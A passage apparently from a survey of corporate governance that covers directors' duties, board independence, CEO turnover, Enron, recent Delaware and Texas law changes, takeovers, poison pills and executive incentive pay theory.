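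Courts enforce the two duties very differently. If directors have no personal stake in a decision, inform themselves and act in good faith, the "business judgment rule" stops a court from asking whether the decision was wise. The rule exists because judges know less about business than directors do, and failed risks look foolish in hindsight. Liability would also make directors too timid. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 60% chance of bringing in $30 million and a 40% chance of bringing in nothing. On average it earns $8 million, so shareholders with many investments should want it. A director who might have to repay the $10 million personally would turn it down.

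In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for carelessly agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a short oral presentation. The following year Delaware's legislature allowed companies to exempt their directors from damages for breaches of care, but not for disloyalty, and a great many did.

The law therefore works far better against self-dealing than against the other kinds of drift. It can deal with concealed perks, but it does little about low effort that falls short of gross neglect. It also does little about empire building, since buying an unrelated business at a fair price breaks no duty. Only someone with authority over the chief executive can stop such a purchase, and in a company without a large shareholder that means the board.

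### Proposing a decision and approving it

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, gave the best-known account of what a board is for. They divided every decision into four steps. For a new factory, someone proposes it (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone builds it (implementation), and someone checks how it turned out and rewards or penalises those responsible (monitoring). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

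A shopkeeper can do all four, because a bad decision costs the shopkeeper money. Managers of a large company bear little of the cost of their mistakes, so Fama and Jensen predicted that such a company would not let the same person both manage and control a decision. Large companies separate the two roles at every level. Auditors recommend, for instance, that whoever sends out the bills should not record the payments. Fama and Jensen found the same division in universities, mutual insurers and big law partnerships, which have no outside shareholders but whose decision-makers also use other people's money. Nearly all of these organizations have a board at the top that can hire, fire and pay the senior managers.

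A board depends heavily on the company's managers for its information, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. Fama and Jensen's answer was to have several top managers on the board, so that it could hear from each about the others, and to require the board's consent before any of them could be fired. Outside directors would settle disputes among the managers and handle matters such as pay, where managers have an obvious conflict of interest. Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to nominate these outsiders, since managers know what expertise the board lacks. They expected the outsiders' concern for their own reputations, backed by the threat of a takeover, to prevent collusion with managers.

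One argument for boards is that an organisation that controlled its managers badly would have higher costs and lose out to competitors, so the arrangements that survive probably work. This is a fair reason to think that boards are better than no boards, but it gives little reason to think that they work well, because a weak check could survive for decades if every competitor had the same one. Directors are also agents of the shareholders, with aims of their own. Having them watch the managers is an example of relocation of control, in which the agent who checks another also needs checking.

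### The rise of the independent director

In 1950, directors of large American companies were poorly placed to check management. According to *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007), a typical board consisted of the company's senior officers, some outsiders who did business with it, such as its banker or lawyer, and a few nominally independent people whom the chief executive had picked.

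Gordon estimates that independent directors held about 20% of board seats in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. No single study covers the whole period, so he combined several. The longest follows 81 mostly large companies that survived from 1935 to 2000. Their own managers held 49% of the board seats in 1950, 41% in 1970, 26% in 1990 and 16% in 2000. To separate independent outsiders from bankers and lawyers before 1970, Gordon had to assume that the 1970 proportions also applied earlier. This probably overstates the number of independents in 1950 and so understates the change.

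The standard for independence also became stricter. In 1962 the New York Stock Exchange accepted any director who was not a manager as an outside director. The term "independent director" came into common use only in the 1970s, when the Penn Central railroad collapsed and investigators found that many companies had paid bribes and made illegal campaign contributions. Reformers then wanted directors to monitor managers as well as advise them. Companies set up committees of independent directors to choose new board members, a job chief executives had largely done themselves.

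Independent boards were supposed to restrain managers, who resisted them at first but later championed them. Gordon attributes the change to the protection these boards gave managers against hostile takeovers, which courts let the boards obstruct, and against tighter regulation after scandals.

Researchers have not found a sizeable effect of independent directors on company performance. Each company may already have the board that suits it, as Demsetz and Lehn argued about ownership. Independence may also help in some ways and hurt in others, since outsiders know less about the business. Gordon proposes that the benefits spread across the whole economy, because independent directors make accounts more reliable and share prices more informative. This would help investors judge every company, including those with few independent directors, so a comparison between companies would not show most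 of the benefit. Gordon may be right, but the comparison would also show no effect if there were no benefit.

### Dismissing the chief executive

Whether directors remove a failing chief executive is a more direct test of a board than company performance, which depends on many other things. Michael Weisbach (1988), in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, compared boards on which outsiders held at least 60% of the seats with boards dominated by insiders. Chief executives were more likely to resign after poor results in both groups, but the link was stronger where outsiders dominated. Company size, industry and ownership did not seem to explain the difference. Share price movements on the announcement days suggested that investors approved of the removals.

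Chief executives' jobs later became less secure. In *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?* (2012), Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton found that 15.8% of chief executives of large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2007, including departures after takeovers and bankruptcies. From 2000, the figure was 16.8% a year. Departures that did not involve a takeover or bankruptcy followed poor performance relative to the industry, but also bad years for the industry or the whole stock market, over which a chief executive has little influence. Boards had apparently become more responsive to share prices, but not necessarily better at judging managers.

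Most of these departures were not firings. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) put the rate of forced departures at around 2% a year. A rate that low could mean that most chief executives are good or that replacing one is very expensive. To investigate, Taylor modelled a board that gradually learns its chief executive's ability from profits and weighs the gain from a replacement against the cost. The model matched the actual rate only if the average board behaved as if a firing cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this figure to entrenchment, meaning managers' success in protecting their positions, rather than to real costs to shareholders, and estimated that removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by about 3%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how much chief executives differ in ability. If they are roughly right,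 boards do remove failing managers, but only after tolerating a good deal of failure.

Jensen was harsher about boards in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993), an address to the American Finance Association given ten years after he and Fama had explained why boards work. He argued that boards mostly failed, seldom forcing a company to change course until a takeover bid or a crisis left them no choice. Directors, he said, valued politeness above candour, owned few shares, and relied on the chief executive for their agenda and information. His main example was General Motors, whose spending on plant and research during the 1980s had, by his estimate, destroyed tens of billions of dollars of value.

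His timing was slightly unlucky, because the boards of General Motors, IBM and American Express had just pushed out their chief executives. But those removals also fit his argument, because all three companies had been in serious trouble for some time.

### Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, had the sort of board that reformers wanted. Most of its directors were outsiders, and an accounting expert who had been dean of Stanford's business school chaired the audit committee. In 1999 the board set aside the company's code of conduct so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run private partnerships that traded with Enron. The partnerships helped Enron hide debts and inflate profits, and Fastow made more than $30 million from them. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

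This was self-dealing, the kind of drift the law should catch most easily, yet it got through the procedure designed to stop it. Directors with no stake in the partnerships had approved them and ordered safeguards, but did not find out how the safeguards were working or how much Fastow was earning. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, was supposed to give the directors an independent view of the accounts, but in 2000 it earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit.

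Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Chief executives and finance chiefs must now personally certify their company's accounts, and face prison if they knowingly certify false ones. The Act created a public body to inspect auditors, bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires an audit committee of only independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange also began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, though it exempts companies with a 50% shareholder. Gordon cites a survey of large companies in which every board had three or four insiders in 1989, but 91% had two or fewer by 2004.

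The reforms dealt sensibly with the auditor's conflict of interest. The requirement for more independent directors is harder to defend as a lesson of Enron, because Enron already had many independent directors and they knew too little.

### Delaware and Texas

State lawmakers have recently reduced the role of courts and shareholders and relied more on boards. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) reports that press interest in companies leaving the state began with that ruling. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many people saw Senate Bill 21, which Delaware passed in March 2025, as an attempt to win companies back.

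The bill mainly concerns deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Courts used to examine these under the "entire fairness" standard, which *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann, 2026) calls exacting. To avoid that standard, a controller generally needed approval from both an independent committee and the other shareholders. Now one of the two approvals is enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. The committee needs at least two disinterested directors, who must know the material facts and have the power to reject the deal. If they approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, a court cannot block the deal or award damages for breach of duty.

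A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the new law. He alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for a wind project in Idaho. A committee of directors whom the board considered independent had approved the purchase without a vote by the other shareholders (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). In February 2026 the state's Supreme Court upheld the law. It was not asked to decide whether Clearway had overpaid. It held that the Court of Chancery could still hear such claims, even though the remedies had narrowed, and that shareholders had no vested right to the old rules (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*).

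A majority owner can usually dismiss the two directors who now decide whether its deals are fair. The Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove any director without giving a reason, unless the company has a staggered board or special voting rules. The directors may still be honest and tough, but a judge was in a safer position to reject a deal.

Texas has gone further by limiting who can sue. Since 2025 it has let public companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who bring derivative suits. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) describes the first case to test the law, brought by a man who owned 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares and objected to the end of its "Bags Fly Free" policy. Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas’s Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026)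 recounts that Southwest adopted the 3% requirement after he had complained to the board. He would have needed about 14.7 million shares to meet it, and a federal court dismissed the case in March 2026.

The business judgment rule would probably have defeated a suit about baggage fees, and companies reasonably object to paying to defend such cases. But the same 3% threshold applies to suits over self-dealing. At Tesla, which has adopted it, a 3% stake was worth about $42 billion in October 2026, according to *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights* (Sautter and Baheti, 2026). Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach 3%, but Sautter and Baheti point out that small investors mostly hold shares through brokers and have no practical way to find one another. Texas also lets a company refuse to open its records to a shareholder who expects to sue it. The derivative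 suit had been valuable because one small shareholder with a willing lawyer could bring it, which the threshold prevents.

Small shareholders might accept weaker rights in return for better management. Burkart, Miglietta and Ostergaard (2026), in *Shareholder Empowerment and Ownership Structure in a Free-Contracting Environment*, studied 85 Norwegian industrial companies around 1900, when no statute dictated how companies divided power. Shareholders' meetings kept control of most strategic decisions, but companies with mainly small shareholders left more of these decisions to managers, especially those managers knew most about, such as borrowing and buying assets. This supports letting managers run the business, but it only weakly supports the Texas threshold, which limits shareholders' remedies against disloyal managers and which a board can adopt without shareholders' approval.

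Shareholders may also lose the means of putting questions to a vote. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals, most of them non-binding, in the papers they send out before the annual meeting. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to states and companies. According to *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026), Delaware had never expressly settled whether shareholders have such a right. In November a council of lawyers that drafts most changes to Delaware's company law proposed its own framework. Texas already lets a company require a proposer to hold $1 million of its shares or 3% of the votes, whichever is less, and to solicit the holders of 67% of the voting power.

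## Takeovers

Even with courts, disclosure rules and boards, an unhappy small shareholder's only easy remedy is to sell. Henry Manne, a law professor, argued in *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965) that selling can also discipline managers. Poor management lowers the share price, and a low price lets an outsider buy enough votes to replace the managers and profit from the improvement.

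Suppose a company has a million shares. Under its present managers it is worth $100 million, or $100 a share, but good managers could make it worth $130 a share. An outsider offers $120 for every share. If all the shareholders accept, the outsider pays $120 million, replaces the managers and owns a company worth $130 million. The shareholders gain $20 million and the outsider gains $10 million, less legal and banking fees. Because the outsider owns all the shares, it keeps any value above the purchase price, which the winner of a proxy contest would have to share with the other shareholders.

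In 1965, most economists thought that companies merged to cut production costs or reduce competition, and American courts blocked many mergers as anticompetitive. Manne proposed that control of a company is a valuable asset in itself, and that many mergers happen because the buyer expects to run the company better. He offered this as an answer to Berle and Means. Small shareholders may have no real say in choosing managers, but the prospect of a takeover bid gives them "both power and protection commensurate with their interest in corporate affairs". Managers who fear a bid have a reason to run the company well even if none comes.

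This protection starts only once the losses are fairly large. If shareholders in the example insist on a premium of $20 a share and a bid costs $4 million in fees, managers can waste up to $24 million before anyone gains by removing them. The mechanism also works only if share prices reflect the quality of management. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, notes that Manne assumed this before economists generally accepted that markets price such information well. McChesney adds that Manne never specified what better managers would do differently. A share price can also be low because the industry is dying or because investors have misjudged the company, and in the second case a bidder can make money without improving anything.

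### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that a badly run company with many small shareholders may be safe from a takeover. Suppose the outsider in the example will buy at $120 only if a majority of shareholders accept. A shareholder with a hundred shares knows that her decision will not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds without her, her shares will be worth $130 each, so she does better to keep them. If it fails, they will be worth $100 each whatever she decided. She therefore has no reason to sell, and neither do the other small shareholders. The bid fails, and they all miss a gain of $20 a share. The outsider could offer $130, but would make no profit from which to recover the fees.

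The free-rider problem returns when someone tries to buy the shareholders out. *Activism and Takeovers*, by Burkart and Lee, notes that shareholders free-ride on an activist's campaign after it succeeds, whereas in a takeover they claim the benefit in advance by refusing to sell for less than their shares would be worth after the bidder's improvements.

Takeovers do happen, so bidders must have ways round the difficulty. The simplest is to buy some shares quietly at the old price. An outsider who buys 50,000 shares at $100 and then pays the full $130 for the rest still makes $1.5 million on the early purchases. That profit covers the expenses of only a cheap bid, and federal law makes it hard to buy much more in secret, because it requires investors to disclose a stake above 5%. Large shareholders also help, because a fund with 10% of the votes may realise that the bid will fail without its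 shares, which gives it a good reason to sell.

Uncertainty can also help. Lucian Bebchuk showed in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* that Grossman and Hart's result need not hold when a bid's success is uncertain. Suppose the outsider promises to pay $120 for every share offered, even if those shares amount to less than a majority. A shareholder who thinks the bid has a 50% chance of success expects a kept share to be worth $115, halfway between $100 if the bid fails and $130 if it succeeds, so she should sell. She should keep her shares only if she thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds.

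Grossman and Hart's solution was to let the company's charter penalise shareholders who refuse to sell. If the charter allows a successful bidder to take value worth $15 a share from the remaining shareholders, a kept share is worth only $115 and the offer of $120 becomes attractive. Shareholders might sensibly agree to such a rule in advance because it exposes their managers to takeovers, although it also permits self-dealing.

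Bidders in the 1980s found a cruder way to penalise holdouts, the two-tier offer. Suppose a bidder offers $105 a share for half of a company worth $100 a share, and says it will force out the remaining holders at $85 once it has control. Anyone who expects the bid to succeed will hurry to accept, to avoid getting $85 for all their shares. If everyone accepts, the bidder buys half of each person's shares at $105 and half at $85, and pays an average of $95. Because this pressure can make a bid succeed even when it leaves every shareholder poorer, managers had at least one reasonable argument for resisting takeovers.

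### Free cash flow and debt

Manne's bidder replaces poor managers with better ones. Michael Jensen thought the greater problem was that competent managers of rich companies would not return spare cash to shareholders. His *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money, but managers inclined to empire building would rather keep it. Keeping it also helps the company grow, which creates senior posts into which managers can promote people.

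Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. But consumption was falling, and the industry needed to shrink. Its managers went on exploring, although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought makers of electrical and office equipment. When oil companies announced more spending on exploration, their share prices tended to fall, whereas investors usually welcomed higher investment by industrial companies.

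Managers can break a promise to pay higher dividends, but debt is harder to escape. Suppose a company with $100 million of free cash flow a year borrows $800 million at 10% interest and uses the money to buy back its own shares. The shareholders get $800 million at once, and the managers have to pay the lenders $80 million a year or risk being taken to bankruptcy court. That leaves the managers only $20 million a year to waste. However, a company that borrows too heavily may fail in a bad year even if its business is sound. Jensen thought debt suited mature companies with few good projects, not fast-growing ones that already have to ask investors for money. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* points out that mature companies dominate the public markets, so his argument applies widely.

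Share prices fitted the theory fairly well. When companies swapped debt for their common shares, the price rose by about 22% on average over two days, and when they did the reverse it fell by about 10%. Lower taxes explain only part of the rise. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits, but prices also rose when they replaced common shares with preferred shares, which have a fixed dividend but no tax advantage.

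In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors, often including the managers, borrows most of the price of a company, buys all its shares and takes it off the stock exchange. Jensen found that debts of ten times the owners' investment were not uncommon. At that ratio, investors buying a company for $1.1 billion borrow $1 billion and put in $100 million. A management team with $15 million can own 15% of the company, whereas the same sum would buy less than 1.5% without debt. The other investors control the board and have enough at stake to watch the managers closely. In many buyouts, investors bought the riskier debt and the shares together in fixed proportions, so lenders and owners were largely the same people and had less reason to fight if the company missed a payment.

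So much debt magnifies both gains and losses. If the company's value rises by 10%, to $1.21 billion, the owners' $100 million more than doubles. If it falls by 10%, they lose everything. In 1986 Jensen reported that very few buyouts had ended in bankruptcy, but he cautioned that a proper test would need another recession, which came in 1990. Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein found that about a third of the buyouts completed after 1985 defaulted on their debts, mostly because the buyers had paid too much. Operating profits had generally improved, but not by enough to cover the interest. The Canadian developer Robert Campeau bought Federated Department Stores for about $7.7 billion in 1988 and went bust. Kaplan calculated that Federated ended up worth about $1.6 billion more than if it had kept pace with the stock market, but the sellers had already collected much more than that gain.

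### Who gained in the 1980s

Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the 500 largest American industrial companies, or 28%, lost their independence during the 1980s. In his 1987 paper *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen listed several causes of the takeovers. The government had relaxed its antitrust policy and deregulated industries such as transport and banking, and other industries had to shrink. Companies could also now fund takeovers with "junk bonds", high-interest debt with a substantial risk of default, so even a small firm could bid for a very large one. Oil and gas companies accounted for 26% of takeovers by value between 1981 and 1984 but only about 14% of the stock market.

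Of roughly 3,300 deals in 1986, only 40 were hostile tender offers, in which a bidder appeals directly to shareholders over the managers' objections. This number was still a record, and Jensen argued that many managers agreed to friendly deals only because they feared a hostile one. Other managers reorganised their companies before anyone could buy them. Phillips Petroleum and Unocal did so under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20% and 35%.

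Hostile bidders tended to choose the kind of company that Manne's theory predicts. Morck and colleagues compared hostile and friendly takeovers among the Fortune 500 and found that the targets of hostile bids were less likely than average to have a founding family in charge, and that their managers owned fewer shares. Hostile targets also had a low Tobin's Q for their industries, which suggests that they were getting poor results from their assets. Friendly targets were smaller and younger than other large companies but otherwise much like them, and often sold themselves when a founder decided to retire.

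Takeovers clearly benefited the shareholders of the companies that were bought. Jensen estimated their gains from mergers and takeovers between 1977 and 1986 at $346 billion. In hostile offers they had recently received about 50% more than the market price. The buyers' shareholders did far less well. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, judged that bidders roughly broke even overall and lost slightly in tender offers during the 1980s. This fits Grossman and Hart's argument that shareholders who hold out for the improved value leave the bidder with no profit, though competition between bidders has the same effect. One possible reason companies still bid is that their managers may be empire builders themselves, and so willing to overpay.

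Shareholders can receive a 50% premium without the company becoming more productive, because the money might come from someone else. Bhagat and colleagues tried to trace its source in all 62 hostile contests between 1984 and 1986 with a price of at least $50 million, 50 of which ended in a sale. Merged accounts do not separate the buyer from the company it bought, so the researchers searched annual reports, filings and newspapers for layoffs, sales of divisions, tax savings and cuts in investment at each target. This approach misses anything that went unreported, so it understates most of the changes.

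Layoffs explained perhaps 10% to 20% of the average premium and fell disproportionately on senior office staff. Tax savings were usually somewhat smaller, though very large in management buyouts. Big cuts in investment were rare, which fits poorly with Jensen's view that the gains came from stopping wasteful projects. Hostile takeovers mainly broke up the conglomerates that earlier managers had built. Buyers sold off about 30% of what they had acquired, mostly to companies already in the same line of business, and 72% of all the assets ended up with such companies. Raiders, investment firms and management teams held only about 20% after two or three years.

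Bhagat and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining gain came from efficiency. Companies that buy their competitors may save money on research and distribution, but they may also be able to raise prices. Layoffs are also hard to interpret. Suppose a company pays a middle manager $80,000 a year, and after a takeover he loses his job and finds another at $50,000. The economy gains if his old work was useless, but if his employer had implicitly promised him higher pay later in return for loyal service when he was young, much of the saving is money that the shareholders have taken from him. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that takeovers often broke such promises. Their main example was the airline TWA, where wage cuts after Carl Icahn's takeover were worth more than the entire premium. Jensen replied that deregulation would have forced airlines to cut wages anyway. He was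 probably right about airlines, but his reply does not apply to industries without new low-cost competitors.

Critics also feared that managers under threat of takeover would neglect long-term research. Jensen cited an SEC study of 324 companies, which found that companies with high research spending were no more likely to become targets and that share prices rose when companies announced more research. This is decent evidence that investors did not punish research, but weaker evidence about whether managers cut it because they feared a takeover. Jensen believed that some managers were shortsighted.

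*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits and that corporate lawyers have relied on it far too heavily. But most mergers are friendly, so their disappointing results are only indirect evidence about the few hostile bids meant to remove managers. The case for those bids is better, because the targets had been doing badly, the sellers' gains were very large, and the bidders' losses were too small to account for those gains.

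### Poison pills and state laws

Managers fought back in several ways. Some paid "greenmail", buying back a raider's shares at a premium that other shareholders did not get. Share prices tended to fall when they did, apparently because a takeover had become less likely. The most effective defence was the shareholder rights plan, or "poison pill", which lawyers invented in the early 1980s. In a later opinion, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick describes it as a response to two-tier offers and as one of the strongest defences against hostile bids.

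A poison pill is a threat to make a bidder's shares much less valuable. In the common version, if anyone buys more than a set portion of the company, such as 20%, without the board's consent, every other shareholder may buy new shares at half price. If a company has a million shares at $100 each, a bidder might buy 200,000 of them for $20 million. The other holders have 800,000 shares, and each share lets its owner buy four new ones at $50. If they all do so, the company issues 3.2 million shares and receives $160 million. It is now worth $260 million and has 4.2 million shares, worth about $62 each. The bidder's stake has fallen from 20% to less than 5%, and its value from $20 million to about $12.4 million. Because the bidder loses this $7.6 million to the other shareholders, almost nobody triggers a pill deliberately.

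A board can adopt or cancel a poison pill without asking the shareholders, so a bidder has to win over the directors or replace them. Household International, a finance company, adopted one before any bidder had appeared. Quimbee's *Moran v. Household International, Inc* explains that if a bidder offered to buy 30% of the shares, or bought 20%, Household's shareholders got the right to buy the bidder's shares at half price after it had taken over. One of the directors sued, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, and other companies quickly copied it.

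The court also said that judges would look harder than usual at a board that refused to withdraw its pill when a real bid arrived. Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman point out in *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills* that the court left the limits largely undefined, and that lawyers argued about them for the next 25 years. The eventual answer favoured boards. Air Products spent more than a year trying to buy Airgas, a distributor of industrial gases, and eventually offered $70 a share. Airgas had a staggered board, so Air Products could replace only a third of the directors at the first annual meeting. Its nominees won those seats, but then agreed with the other directors that $70 was too little. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the board keep its pill, and Air Products gave up.

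Airgas's shareholders did well out of the rejection. In 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to pay $143 a share, about twice the rejected offer, when the stock market as a whole had risen by a little over half since that offer. One case cannot show that boards usually reject bids for good reasons, but this one does show how much power the pill gives them, because many shareholders had wanted to sell at $70 and could not.

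Managers also sought help from Congress and the states. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives from the 200 largest companies, campaigned hard for restrictions on takeovers. Congress considered dozens of bills but had passed none by August 1987. Jensen counted a dozen states, including New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, that had recently passed anti-takeover laws, and more followed. Many were "business combination" laws, which typically make anyone who buys a large stake without the board's approval wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Few raiders who borrowed to buy the shares can wait that long, because they usually need the company's assets to repay the debt.

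### What protected managers did

The state laws let economists study managers whose jobs had suddenly become safer. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compared changes at companies whose states passed such laws with changes at companies elsewhere. An anti-takeover law covers companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories are. They could therefore compare two plants in Ohio whose owners were incorporated in different states, only one of which had a new law. A local boom or slump could not explain a difference between the plants, because both faced the same local economy.

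Wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers left to themselves may prefer a quiet life, without quarrels over pay or painful closures, to building empires. If so, Jensen's theory describes only some managers, and low effort deserves more attention. The result also suggests that drift is not pure waste, because the workers who received higher wages were better off.

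Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry challenged this kind of study in 2018. The method assumes that a new law made managers safer from takeover and was passed for reasons unconnected with the companies, and they argued that both assumptions often fail. A business combination law adds little where a court has already approved the poison pill, or where a company already has strong defences. Other takeover laws and court rulings changed at about the same time. Some companies had lobbied for their state's law, often because they already faced a takeover threat, and those companies may have differed from the rest before the law passed. When Karpoff and Wittry allowed for these complications, the results of several earlier studies changed substantially. The estimates from these laws are therefore much less secure than they once looked, and the quiet-life result needs support from other evidence,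 although the criticism doesn't show that protected managers behave well.

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2003) looked at the defences that companies had adopted for themselves. They counted how many of 24 provisions restricting shareholders' rights, such as staggered boards and poison pills, applied to each of about 1,500 large companies. During the 1990s, an investor who bought the companies with the fewest provisions and sold short those with the most would have earned about 8.5% a year more than expected.

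Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found no sign of that extra return between 2000 and 2008, and proposed that investors had learned to tell the two groups apart. Once share prices reflect the cost of entrenched managers, a buyer no longer profits by avoiding them, just as buyers in Jensen and Meckling's model lose nothing on perks they foresee. In line with this explanation, companies with many defences still had lower market values and weaker operating results after 2000. Those differences do not prove that the defences caused them, because managers of struggling companies have the most reason to protect themselves.

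### Hostile bids and private equity since the 1980s

Hostile bids declined sharply after 1990. In the 1980s managers contested between 20% and 40% of tender offers in most years, but in the 1990s they contested 15% or fewer, and contested offers have remained unusual since. One reason is the poison pill, and another is that many managers now own enough shares or options to profit from a sale. An investor who wants a company to change can also press for it without buying the whole company, as activist hedge funds do.

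Large hostile bids still occur. In December 2025 Paramount Skydance offered $30 a share directly to the shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery, whose board had just agreed to a deal with Netflix. Boards often use a pill to gain time. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in April 2022, its board adopted a pill the next day, then accepted his original price ten days later. Few large companies now keep a pill permanently, because institutional investors dislike them, but a board can adopt one overnight, so a company without a pill is not much easier to take over. Courts impose some limits. In 2021 McCormick struck down a pill at the Williams Companies, a pipeline operator, that took effect when an investor's stake reached only 5%.

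Leveraged buyouts became a permanent industry, known as private equity. A private equity firm raises a fund from pension funds, insurers and other investors, uses it together with borrowed money to buy companies, and usually sells them within several years. While it owns a company, it appoints the board, gives the managers a substantial stake and can dismiss them quickly. In 1989 Jensen predicted that companies organised like this would replace public ones in much of the economy. Ma and Shleifer note that this did not happen, although buyout deals reached $350 billion in 2019.

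Today's buyouts are usually friendly and rely less on debt than those Jensen studied. In September 2025 a group of investors agreed to buy the video game maker Electronic Arts for about $55 billion, a record for a leveraged buyout. They planned to borrow about $20 billion, well under half the price. A friendly buyer can still replace poor managers after the purchase, but it needs the board's agreement first, so a board determined to protect its chief executive can refuse the offer. Private equity also moves control to another agent, because the firm that watches the managers acts for the fund's investors. These investors usually commit their money for about ten years, and many of them are pension funds investing other people's savings.

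## Incentive pay

Boards have also tried to make managers want what shareholders want by paying them more when the company does well. But the board usually decides what to reward and how generously, and the chief executive may have a good deal of influence over the board.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out much of the theory in 1979 and restated it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). He writes a company's result as

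x = e + ε

where e is the manager's effort and ε is luck. The owner sees x but cannot tell how much of it is luck. A fixed salary gives the manager no financial reason to try harder. Letting him keep the whole result in return for a fixed rent would give him every reason to, but would also make him bear all the luck, and most people want extra pay for bearing risk.

An example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars a year, shows the trade-off. Effort that adds e to profit costs the manager e²/20 in trouble and lost leisure. If he keeps a fraction α of the profit, he will work until e = 10α. Bearing all of the company's luck would be as bad for him as losing 5 for certain, and this burden rises with the square of his share. Owner and manager together gain

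10α − 5α² − 5α²

which is the added profit, less the trouble of producing it, less the burden of the risk. A fixed salary (α = 0) gains them nothing. Neither does α = 1, because the risk uses up everything the effort is worth. The best share is a half, which gains them 2.5. If luck made profits three times as variable, bearing all of it would cost the manager 45 instead of 5, and the best share would fall to 10%. A small stake for the head of a very large company is therefore not in itself evidence of a bad contract.

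Holmström also showed that pay should depend on a further measure only if it adds information about what the agent did. Suppose good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. An insurer should then charge the customer a fixed sum for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss. By the same logic, a board setting a chief executive's pay should consider rival companies' results, because a company's good year is weak evidence of what its chief executive did if the whole industry did well.

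The model has a single kind of effort, but managers have many duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that pay for one duty draws attention away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. If the neglected work matters enough, a fixed wage can be best even when some results are easy to measure and the agent responds strongly to money. An employer can also give the measurable tasks and the other tasks to different people, or forbid outside work that competes for the agent's time.

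Nobody can split a chief executive's job in this way. Tying pay to the share price partly solves the problem, because investors try to value research, reputation and other things that this year's profit leaves out. But they can value only what they can see, and a manager who is about to sell his shares gains from hiding bad news. Holmström considers it clearly unsound that companies in the 1990s let executives sell their options so quickly. The theory also assumes that the agent wants money and dislikes risk, which is true of most people but might not be true of an AI system.

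### $3.25 for every $1,000

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, found that an American chief executive's wealth changed by about $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. A chief executive who wasted $10 million of shareholders' money would therefore lose about $32,500. Most of the loss would come from shares the executive owned, and relatively little from changes in pay or the risk of dismissal.

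*CEO Incentives* (1990), a companion article for managers, reported that chief executives of large public companies owned ten times as large a percentage of the stock in the 1930s as in the 1980s. So the holdings that Berle and Means had thought too small to matter were large by later standards. Jensen and Murphy wanted boards to give chief executives substantial shareholdings, tie cash pay much more closely to results, and dismiss poor performers more readily. They blamed politics for the weak incentives because they thought public anger had discouraged boards from paying very large rewards, even for excellent results.

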